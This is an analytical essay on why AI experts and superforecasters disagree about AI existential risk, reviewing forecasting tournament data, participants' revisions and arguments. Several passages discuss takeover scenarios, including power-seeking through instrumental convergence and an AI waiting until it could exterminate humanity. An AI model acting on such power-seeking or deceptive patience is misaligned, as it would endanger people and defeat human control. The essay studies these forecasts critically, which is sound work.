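Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff chose about 11 of the most promising, turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone to spend around ten minutes on each. This produced 33 short questions. Participants also spent about an hour each on four questions that were worded more carefully, three of which were fuller versions of short ones. Of the 37 questions, 36 were about events by 2030 and one was about economic growth by 2070.

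By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still thought their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

### How far the estimates moved

These are the two groups' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

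| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's individual forecasts at the end of the study, as Rosenberg and colleagues list them, average 23.4%, not 23.8%, but the difference is too small to matter.

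Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, five kept them and nobody raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one kept theirs. The remaining skeptic, who had the lowest starting figure, only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose, but their mean fell because the group's two highest estimates came down, from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%.

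The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but this is weak evidence that debate brought the groups closer together. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one person's revision can move it. In the concerned group, the person in that position went from 25% to 20%, while the five people above stayed at 30% or more and the five below all finished under 20%. If that one person had not changed their estimate, the group's median would still have been 25%. The rise in the skeptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12% also depended on one person's revision.

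The mean uses everyone's forecast, but one person's large change can move it a lot. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean.

### Why people changed their estimates

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy and public reactions to AI as the reason. OpenAI's GPT-4 had become available shortly before the study began, and politicians and the public were starting to respond. The person who halved a 60% estimate said the change was partly due to a shift in public opinion, which had made a slowdown in AI research more likely, and mentioned a statement about AI risk that many of the field's leading figures had just signed. The participant at the median, who went from 25% to 20%, said people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

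The third, who went from 21% to 18%, is harder to classify. This participant now thought the European Union and the United States would probably adopt regulation that reduced the risk. The participant said the change came mainly from thinking more deeply about regulation, which the original estimate had left out. Eight weeks of discussion may have prompted that thinking, even if no particular argument did.

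Another participant went from 65% to 55% because the forum discussions and short forecasts had made it seem more likely that AI would take over without soon killing everyone. The definition did not count that outcome, so the estimate fell even though the participant had not become much more optimistic about keeping control of AI. A fifth participant had used the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived as a guide to what AI might do to people. New evidence suggested that the record was less bleak than the participant had thought, and the estimate fell from 22.9% to 17.5%. The sixth went from 4% to 2.4% and gave no reason.

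The fifth participant's revision is small, but it is some evidence against the charge of possibilistic reasoning. Someone whose estimate rested only on a vivid story would have no reason to lower it after learning that extinctions had historically been rarer than they thought. The revisions over policy also show that some participants with high estimates changed them in response to news. However, the worried participants were willing to accept all this information as relevant. Nobody in the group reported lowering their estimate because a skeptic had shown that an argument for AI risk was wrong.

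Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that concerned participants often told the institute they expected particular AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet a few of them changed their estimates a good deal when politicians began paying attention to AI during the study. People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, which is a problem for a study that relied on asking them.

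The skeptics gave more varied reasons. One raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. They later lowered it below its starting point because they expected regulation and a retreat from open-source work to slow the technology down. Another went from 0.4% to 1.1%, worried that conflict might be most likely while AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. A third thought AI might become so useful that people would deploy it even where it could do serious harm.

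Some of the skeptics' revisions had little to do with AI. One skeptic had worked through questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which break the path to an AI catastrophe into steps, and got a result about a hundredth of their existing estimate of 0.2%. They admitted that they had rounded up, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, but lowered the estimate only to 0.1%. Another skeptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

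The most careful argument came from a skeptic who started at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. On a call, this participant guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But a consistent forecaster's estimate today, p, should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 50% chance that the estimate will stay at p and a 50% chance that it will rise to a higher number, r, the average is (p + r)/2, which is more than p, so today's estimate must be too low.

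The participant saw this and multiplied the estimate by ten, and later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". This hundredfold revision added less than 0.00001 percentage points to the skeptics' mean. It suggests that the participant did not hold any particular number very firmly, and that ratios between such tiny estimates deserve little weight.

Counting changed minds may be too narrow a way to judge the exercise. Some of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said their projects were worthwhile because they showed when each side's intuition held, even though neither side gave up its theory. The institute also wanted to find out where the two sides disagreed, as well as to reduce the disagreement.

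### What the sample can support

Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about how much it mattered that the skeptics had not been persuaded. One, a superforecaster who had worked on the tournament but not the collaboration, thought it counted against the worried side, because supporters of a long, informal argument should trust it less when careful people spend many hours on it and still find it weak. A participant in the collaboration objected that the institute had picked these superforecasters because they considered the risk from AI low, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random.

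One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group took a middle position. This expert said the skeptics were bound to start with low estimates, but they could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised those estimates by a few percentage points, and they didn't. The superforecaster added that the tournament had not selected its superforecasters for skepticism, and they had hardly changed their estimates either.

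The skeptics' low starting estimates were only part of the selection problem. By the time the institute chose them, they had already spent months in the tournament, where many people argued for higher estimates. Choosing people who were still below 1% afterwards meant choosing people whom those arguments had not persuaded. Neither study tested a thorough debate on a broad sample of superforecasters, because the tournament's debate was patchy and the collaboration's, though much better, involved skeptics who were unusually likely to resist it.

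Open Philanthropy's staff recommended some of the debaters and much of the reading, provided one of the outside speakers, and would have supplied the panel to decide whether AI was to blame. If this biased the study, it was probably towards concern about AI, so it can't easily explain why the skeptics remained skeptical. It matters more for the concerned group, because many of its members came through the foundation's contacts and the wider effective altruism movement, and may have learned about AI risk from the same people and essays. Their 11 estimates may therefore contain much less information than 11 independent ones would.

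The preparation also makes the study a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would. Skeptics studied the concerned side's case, questioned specialists about it and worked more than twice as many hours. The concerned participants heard the opposing case mainly from the skeptics themselves. The results don't rule out that their estimates might have fallen further if they had spent another 50 hours on the best skeptical writing.

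The institute also had no comparison group of similar people who gave forecasts in April and again at the end of May without joining the debate. Such a group would have shown how much of the change in forecasts came from the news. The only evidence on this is the reasons participants gave for their own forecasts, and several gave none.

Even a perfect sample would not solve the problem of forecasting to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, while the collaboration's question covered 77 years, about 130 times as long. Tetlock and others have found that experts' 25-year forecasts can beat simple extrapolation from past rates on some kinds of question, but are much less accurate than their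 forecasts over two years or less. Participants on both sides knew this. Stella, in the concerned group, called their own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus thought long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable.

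## The case that expert estimates come from worst-case reasoning

Several skeptics in the collaboration accused the concerned group of something close to possibilistic reasoning, though they didn't use the term. Blake made the case most fully, in an exchange that Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce. Blake wrote that AI could lead to a nearly infinite number of futures, but that the concerned participants had a "far easier time envisioning" catastrophic ones than benign ones. Blake thought this bias had pushed their forecasts above the actual risk, but did not call the catastrophes impossible or object to precaution.

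### How imagination could inflate an estimate

People who work on AI risk spend much of their time thinking of ways AI could cause a disaster, and after a few years they can describe dozens. Few of them write equally detailed accounts of futures in which AI is useful and mildly disappointing. If they are subject to the availability heuristic, each new scenario will raise their estimate of the risk, even when it adds no evidence. Talking with colleagues who do the same work may make this worse by supplying more scenarios. Blake complained that the concerned group spent too much time among like-minded people "gaming out doom-loop scenarios".

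Such an error would be hard to catch. Blake quoted a researcher who acknowledged that people cannot yet test arguments about AI risk by observation or with mathematics that accurately captures the problem.

The skeptics also thought one step in the argument moved from "possible" to "likely" without enough support. Concerned participants expected advanced AI to seek power because of instrumental convergence. Skeptics replied that theory shows AI systems could behave this way, but not that they probably will. Gus thought a superintelligent AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hostile. He put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, and said a few other skeptics would find that high. Claire, another skeptic, considered benevolence as probable as malevolence. Blake said an AI might kill everyone by accident through a vast engineering project, but that training might instead give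 it a dog-like need to please people.

These replies apply the first of Hansson's checks on mere possibility arguments, which is whether an opposite outcome is just as plausible. The concerned participants argued that it isn't, because an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources, while only a narrow range of goals would lead it to protect people. This is a claim about what proportion of goals are dangerous, so it concerns likelihood as well as possibility.

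A skeptic called Eve challenged it with an argument from Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the technology company Yandex. Plakhov expects engineers to give AI systems bounded goals, with limits on time and resources. A machine with such a goal would do worse by making a quadrillion paper clips in a year than by making a billion in six months, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied by citing a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and a colleague, according to which many agents tend to seek power even when their goals are bounded. Wesley agreed that this was not a general proof of AI risk.

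How much such results matter depends on how training selects goals. If developers picked goals at random, the proportion of dangerous ones would be very important. But Dean, another skeptic, expected AI trained on human data to absorb human goals and values, in which case most of the dangerous goals would never arise. The concerned group may have overestimated the risk by counting goals that training wouldn't produce. That would be a mistake about machine learning, which people can make without being carried away by a vivid story.

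Blake also listed earlier alarms that had not come true, including the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet and the millennium bug. The list is a fair reason not to trust a theory just because it sounds well reasoned. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the AI risk, because anyone alive to compile such a list will find that every past prediction of human extinction was wrong.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates without a basis

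Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to putting probabilities on AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but AI extinction has no comparable past cases. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has a theory of that quality for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they think deserves weight only if the forecaster has shown skill at this kind of question. Ordinary accuracy scores can't show that skill, because they hardly penalise people who exaggerate very small risks.

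Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers' estimates are too high because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to enter the field.

Most of their objection applies equally to low estimates. If nobody has a sound basis for the experts' 3%, nobody has one for the superforecasters' 0.38% either. A critic who accepts the objection cannot use the lower figure to show that the higher one is inflated, and would need to find a flaw in how the experts reached theirs.

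Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) comes closer to making the possibilism charge. It calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out whether it is through further research. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. A forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that the theory of power-seeking AI is right, and a 30% chance of extinction if it is, and so report 3%. This is a legitimate probability, but most of the uncertainty is about whether the danger exists at all.

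A few months before the first essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended such estimates in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that people need some way to express how likely a one-off event is, and that words such as "unlikely" convey the same judgement less clearly. Governments can't easily avoid making such judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. This works for measures such as better computer security, but it gives little help with something as costly as a long halt to AI development, whose value depends heavily on how likely the disaster is.

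### Worry about AI and worry about everything

In the tournament, estimates for AI, nuclear war and biological threats were correlated, as they would be if some participants had a general habit of worst-case thinking. But the correlation could arise without such a habit. Suppose every expert gave 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, while every superforecaster gave 0.38% and 0.074%. Across all participants, the two estimates would be perfectly correlated simply because the groups differed. The experts' higher estimates could come from imagining worst cases, from a more general belief that the world is fragile and can change abruptly, or from the influence of the effective altruism movement, which takes all these dangers seriously.

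In the institute's publications, Karger and colleagues and Rosenberg and colleagues both emphasise that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. The disagreement over AI was clearly larger in percentage points. The gap on extinction was about 2.6 points for AI and 0.5 points for nuclear war, according to figures that a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement took from the full report. But the experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. By this measure the two disagreements were similar, so an explanation that applies only to AI would leave the one about nuclear war unexplained.

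AI experts supplied the first expert median and nuclear experts the second. Each group gave a higher estimate for its own subject than superforecasters did. The specialists may have chosen their subject because it worried them, spent years picturing the disaster, or learned something that generalists don't know. A better test would compare the two groups' estimates for both subjects. If AI experts gave higher estimates than nuclear experts for AI but not for nuclear war, this would suggest that the cause was expertise or long familiarity with one disaster. If they gave higher estimates for both, a general habit or outlook would be more likely. The correlation across risks suggests a general habit or outlook, but it can't distinguish worst-case thinking from a pessimistic starting assumption.

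Familiar disasters may also have influenced the superforecasters. Their median forecast was 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord instead judged engineered pandemics about 30 times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The commenter had read the forecasters' explanations and thought they raised the right considerations but put nuclear extinction too high. Decades of films and public warnings have made nuclear war easy to picture, which might partly explain the forecast. Nobody has tested this, but if vividness distorts forecasts, there is no reason to expect it to affect only the experts.

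### What the groups expected by 2100

The collaboration provides a more detailed test. At one participant's suggestion, the institute asked both groups to divide their probability for 2100 among separate outcomes, including extinction, lesser disasters and several futures in which people do reasonably well. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. It measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10, a score that was about 5.7 for 2020 to 2022.

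Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction deliberately | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI or its users more than halve the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through deliberate misuse | 2% | 4% |
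| Well-being below 4, mainly through AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |

By far the largest disagreements are about AI itself causing extinction. The two groups' rounded medians differ by a factor of 600 for intentional extinction and 300 for unintentional extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues put the first factor at 800, apparently because they used unrounded figures. The factor is about 18 for extinction through human misuse of AI, and about five or less for everything short of extinction.

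If the concerned group tended to inflate bad outcomes in general, it should have given higher estimates for the lesser harms too. It did so for the loss of more than half the population, but the skeptics thought dismal well-being was more likely, whether caused by AI itself or by human misuse, such as a global surveillance state. For misuse, the skeptics' median of 4% exceeded the estimates of at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

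The format may have contributed to this, but its effect is too small to explain the result. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so someone who puts a lot of probability on extinction has less left for other harms. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%. Considering only the remaining 84.5% raises the group's 2% for misery through misuse to just about 2.4%.

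The result for well-being above 8 is harder to reconcile with Blake's complaint. The concerned group gave this outcome, the best on the list, a probability of 38%. That was the group's highest probability for any outcome and almost three times the skeptics' 13.5%. People who found disasters much easier to imagine than benign futures would be unlikely to answer this way. The concerned group seems to have expected AI to change the world enormously, for better or worse, whereas the skeptics put most of their probability on intermediate futures.

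A critic could reply that paradise and extinction are both more vivid than a future of middling life satisfaction. This version of the charge fits the table better than Blake's. But the same pattern would follow from a fairly simple theory that AI will become far more capable than people and the result will depend on whether people can control it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

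The survey allows a rough check for the flight-insurance buyers' mistake of valuing the parts at more than the whole. It asked for the chance that any of six bad outcomes would happen before 2100: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population and the two kinds of misery. The concerned group's median was 35%, while its medians for the six separate outcomes add up to only 23.5%. For the skeptics, both figures were about 7.6%. The concerned group therefore shows no sign of the mistake, but this is weak evidence because medians don't have to add up and participants could compare their answers within one survey.

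### From most people to everyone

The groups' medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%, against initial medians for existential catastrophe of 25% and 0.1%. Dividing the second pair by the first gives a rough idea of how often each group expected an enormous disaster to become total:

- For the concerned group, 25/32 is about 78%.
- For the skeptics, 0.1/1 is 10%.

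With the final medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, the shares are about 63% and 12%. These are ratios of medians, so they are only indicative. An extinction that took longer than five years might also count as an existential catastrophe without meeting the 60% test. Still, the survey of outcomes gives similar results. If we add the three medians for extinction to the median for losing more than half the population, extinction makes up about 76% of the total for the concerned group and 6% for the skeptics.

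The skeptics' and the concerned group's initial median estimates for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. This is the product of a 32-fold difference over whether AI would kill most people and a nearly eightfold difference over whether such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe. If the skeptics had accepted the concerned group's view on the second question alone, their estimate would have risen only from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

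A concerned participant called Pascal noticed this pattern and asked the forum about it. The answers varied widely, which the medians don't show. Pascal thought the deaths of 60% of people were about 20% more likely than the deaths of nearly everyone, so about 83% of these disasters would be almost total. Hank, a skeptic, thought 60% deaths were four to five times as likely as extinction, which implies a share of 20% to 25%. Blake gave the two outcomes probabilities of 1.5% and 0.1%, a share of about 7%. But Dean, also a skeptic, gave 2.1% and 1.5%, a share of about 71%. Dean's low overall estimate suggests that someone can expect most disasters on this scale to be total without being especially worried about AI.

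The concerned participants gave reasons for the high share, which would otherwise be a sign of fixation on the worst case. Riley argued that an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity would probably not care about the remaining 40%. It might take their energy and materials, remove them as a threat, or destroy their surroundings while building something else. Pascal expected an AI capable of killing 60% of people to be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone.

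The skeptics had different disasters in mind. Hank imagined a genetically modified rice crop failing, or an AI-designed weapon disabling electronics, followed by chaos and mass death. Others thought of wars and terrorist attacks, in which the people responsible would usually want someone on their own side to survive. Ike thought a powerful AI would have no reason to fear the survivors. Kim saw a tension in the concerned group's argument, because a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate people, while a weaker one has more reason to try but is more likely to fail.

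These are disagreements about the motives and abilities of a future AI, and participants could say what would change their minds. Pascal asked whether skeptics would change their estimates if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, a skeptic, said yes. Pascal said the concerned participants' estimate would also change if there were evidence that extermination would always be difficult for any AI. Pascal thought the answer depended on economic growth. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times as large, and Pascal thought an AI would still be unlikely to be able to exterminate humanity with so small a share of its resources without some radical new technology. At 30% a year for 30 years, the economy would be more than 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought this fairly likely. The thresholds are guesses,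 but someone simply gripped by the image of extinction would have little reason to make the risk depend on a growth rate.

Some concerned participants also said that their estimates did not rest on a particular story. Teshi, who put extinction at around 60%, made no strong claim about how it would happen, but expected people to lose control to any AI much more capable than they were. Wesley compared the situation to a car that keeps accelerating while the driver can only steer, and was fairly sure the driver would die but couldn't say exactly how. Concerned participants listed the lack of a concrete story as one of the skeptics' best arguments. Pascal summarised the skeptics' case by saying that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability.

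These participants relied on a general argument and left the details open, so it is harder to claim that vivid scenarios inflated their estimates. The lack of detail also makes their forecasts harder to check. A skeptic can examine a detailed scenario step by step, but has little to test in the argument that something much cleverer would probably find a way. That argument can lead to too high an estimate even if nobody making it has a vivid disaster in mind.

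### Who argued for precaution

After the collaboration, the institute asked participants to name the best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to name precaution among the best arguments for worrying about AI. Claire wrote that people should plan for the worst because nobody knows what advanced AI could do. Eve thought a precautionary approach was appropriate because AI was developing so quickly and would have such dramatic effects. The concerned group mostly gave reasons to think catastrophe was likely, such as the speed of progress, the difficulty of controlling AI and commercial pressure to cut corners.

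The skeptics were summarising their opponents' case, so they may not have accepted the argument themselves, but some clearly did. Blake wanted governments and universities to imagine worst cases and take precautions against them. Blake also saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". Gus considered even a 1% risk high.

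Taken literally, Blake's view resembles the probability neglect in the electric shock experiment. A 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity means 48 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. But Blake may have meant that either probability was high enough to justify every sensible precaution. That would be reasonable for measures with few downsides, but less so for measures that might deprive people of large benefits from AI.

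In either case, Blake's support for worst-case planning did not lead to a high forecast. Blake put the risk of 60% deaths at 1.5%, not 25%, and the risk of existential catastrophe much lower. The clearest support in this study for planning around the worst case came from people with low estimates. Critics who treat demands for precaution as a sign of an exaggerated probability would have picked out the wrong participants.

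The concerned group's reluctance to appeal to precaution is good evidence that its members were not arguing from mere possibility, but much weaker evidence that their probabilities were sound. Someone who puts the risk at 25% doesn't need a special argument for taking unlikely dangers seriously, even if the 25% came from an overactive imagination.

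## The case that superforecasters lacked relevant knowledge

The experts' estimates may have been about right, and the superforecasters' may have been too low because they didn't know enough about AI. In his July 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before they took part. He doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, gave even a clever person enough time to absorb them. He thought some of the "AI experts" might have been in the same position, for instance if they made robot arms.

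Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, recalls in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey thought AI was underhyped. But he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about advanced AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed, and he was "unprepared to explain" his own view. He found their view understandable, because anyone who followed AI through headlines, or through academic reports for lay readers, would have seen 75 years of exaggeration in which powerful AI always seemed to be about 30 years away.

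Rosenberg and colleagues report that other readers suspected the experts had heard too little from thoughtful skeptics. If so, missing knowledge could have made the experts' estimates too high, as well as making the superforecasters' too low.

Superforecasters might have lacked relevant knowledge in three ways. They might not have heard the arguments for AI risk, or they might have had an outdated idea of what AI systems could do. Even those who knew the arguments and the latest results might have lacked the judgement that specialists build up over years and find hard to put into words. A few weeks of reading can supply the arguments, and scoring short-run forecasts can show who was wrong about AI progress, but specialist judgement is much harder to test for.

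### Whether the skeptics knew the arguments

Some tournament participants changed their views when they heard arguments that were new to them. McCluskey's main success at persuasion was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. After McCluskey pointed him to the mathematical methods that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect, the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had similar doubts that they never discussed. In a comment on McCluskey's post, a participant who had entered as an expert reported persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, but admitted that this hadn't made much difference overall. Some of those people hadn't thought of the considerations the expert gave them, and others had misread the questions.

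The superforecasters' estimates fell during the tournament, which counts against this explanation, but the discussions may have filled very few gaps in their knowledge. The tournament had 59 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

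The collaboration covered only AI, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it. At the end, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments for each side. Its researchers then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the other group's arguments for that side.

Many of the answers were similar. James, a skeptic, wrote that extinction or near-extinction was really hard to bring about. Zoe, in the concerned group, said the skeptics' case was that killing everyone is very hard and probably requires an AI that actively wants to do it. Flint, another skeptic, argued that extinction would take a series of outcomes, and that a failure at any step would make it highly improbable. Yael, on the concerned side, made the same point by writing "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that several separate things would all have to happen.

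The skeptics could also state the concerned side's case. Riley, a concerned participant, wrote that economic, political and academic incentives push people to make AI more capable whether or not anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Kim, a skeptic, summarised the same argument as "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't (because they aren't)". Blake, a skeptic playing the role of a concerned participant, accused the skeptics of "smug dismissiveness" and wrote that they had given no convincing reason to stop worrying about instrumental convergence.

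Neither group's summary fully matched the other side's own list of arguments. The concerned group's first argument is that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics' summary of the worried case has nothing equivalent under its main headings, only a more general concern that powerful and poorly understood technology is risky. The concerned group's summary of the skeptical case left out more. It has no heading for the lack of evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, or for the view that 2100 is too soon to expect AI capable of causing extinction. Each person could name only three arguments per side, so people may have understood an omitted argument but ranked it lower. Still, the lists give little reason to think the skeptics understood their opponents less well than their opponents understood them.

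This was a fairly easy test. The institute's own researchers judged how well the lists matched, and they didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. For example, someone can correctly summarise the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek more resources without knowing enough about AI training to tell whether it applies to the resulting systems.

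Rosenberg and colleagues are inconsistent about how strong their evidence is that poor engagement and misunderstanding do not explain the disagreement. They call it "moderate" in the summary and the chapter on this question, but "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because months of argument in the tournament had already failed to persuade the skeptics.

Neither study provides evidence that hearing unfamiliar arguments would move most superforecasters far enough to close the tournament's gap with the AI experts, though it may move a few that far. The skeptics' median rose by a fifth during the collaboration, from 0.10% to 0.12%. If all the tournament's superforecasters had reacted to eight weeks of study in the same way, their median for extinction would have risen from 0.38% to about 0.46%, closing about 3% of the gap. A less stubborn group might have moved further, but it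 would have needed to raise its estimate almost eightfold to reach the experts' 3%.

### Who was right about AI progress

Lack of knowledge about AI is a more promising explanation, because the superforecasters got some of the facts badly wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The tournament had 172 questions by the institute's count, which apparently treats each deadline as a separate question.

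Superforecasters and experts tied in overall accuracy, even when the institute scored experts on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

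On AI, the experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to the results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
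| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad result surprised both groups most. In 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are not independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise performance on all four. Together they therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by much less than the factor of about 65 that multiplying the four ratios would give, and perhaps by not much more than the two to four that a single result provides. Even that is much stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would be. But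 it is evidence about how fast AI improves, and a person can expect rapid improvement without expecting extinction.

The experts' advantage on AI may not have come from knowing more. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and those forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Someone who expected every new technology to advance quickly would have looked well informed about AI without knowing more about it. The AI and climate specialists were presumably different people, so specialists may instead tend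 to be optimistic about the technology they study.

The overall tie is also weak evidence about who would notice a sudden change in a technology, which matters most in the dispute over AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they rewarded people who expected little to change. This is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

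The experts seem to have been less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but they weren't good forecasters either. On average, they gave the four results a probability of about one in four. In an earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters also both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The actual results were far into the upper tail of their forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

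The superforecasters also had few specialists to learn from on technical questions. McCluskey reports that 33 superforecasters, two experts in the field and five other experts answered an optional question about the most computing power anyone would use in an AI experiment. On a related question about the cost of the largest experiment, the domain experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million during the persuasion stages. The most worried participants ended with a forecast of $156 million for 2030, and the skeptics with $100 million. By July 2023 McCluskey had already seen an estimate that the AI company Anthropic would spend as much as $150 million on its next model. With seven years still to go, these final forecasts all looked low, and the experts had probably been closer to the truth before the discussion. McCluskey wondered whether most of the changes in the tournament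 were "the blind leading the blind".

The gaps in knowledge remained during the collaboration. When the institute asked about the future price of computing power, Blake admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" and invited corrections. Eve said the subject was very far from their area of understanding and relied on crude estimates of current trends. In follow-up interviews, two skeptics said they expected limits to what AI could gain from reading text, and would change their views on its progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do. These are factual beliefs that someone with more technical knowledge might have corrected.

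Correcting the skeptics' errors about AI progress would narrow the disagreement between the groups only if the skeptics' estimates of extinction depended on those errors. Some evidence suggests that they didn't depend on them much. By the time of the collaboration, the skeptics knew that AI had been advancing quickly. Eve, Hank and James all named the unexpectedly fast progress as one of the best arguments for worrying, and Eve noted that AI had developed far faster than most fairly recent forecasts had suggested. The group's median estimate still barely moved. Both groups also thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so the skeptics' low estimates of extinction did not rest on a belief that AI would remain weak until then.

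The institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, the least accurate participants should have given the lowest ones.

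That test is weak because the scores combined AI with hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and every other topic. Someone could score well overall and know almost nothing about AI. A better test would use only the AI questions, to see whether the people who foresaw the benchmark results also gave higher estimates of AI extinction. Even then, Karger and colleagues give a reason to expect a weak relationship, since the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

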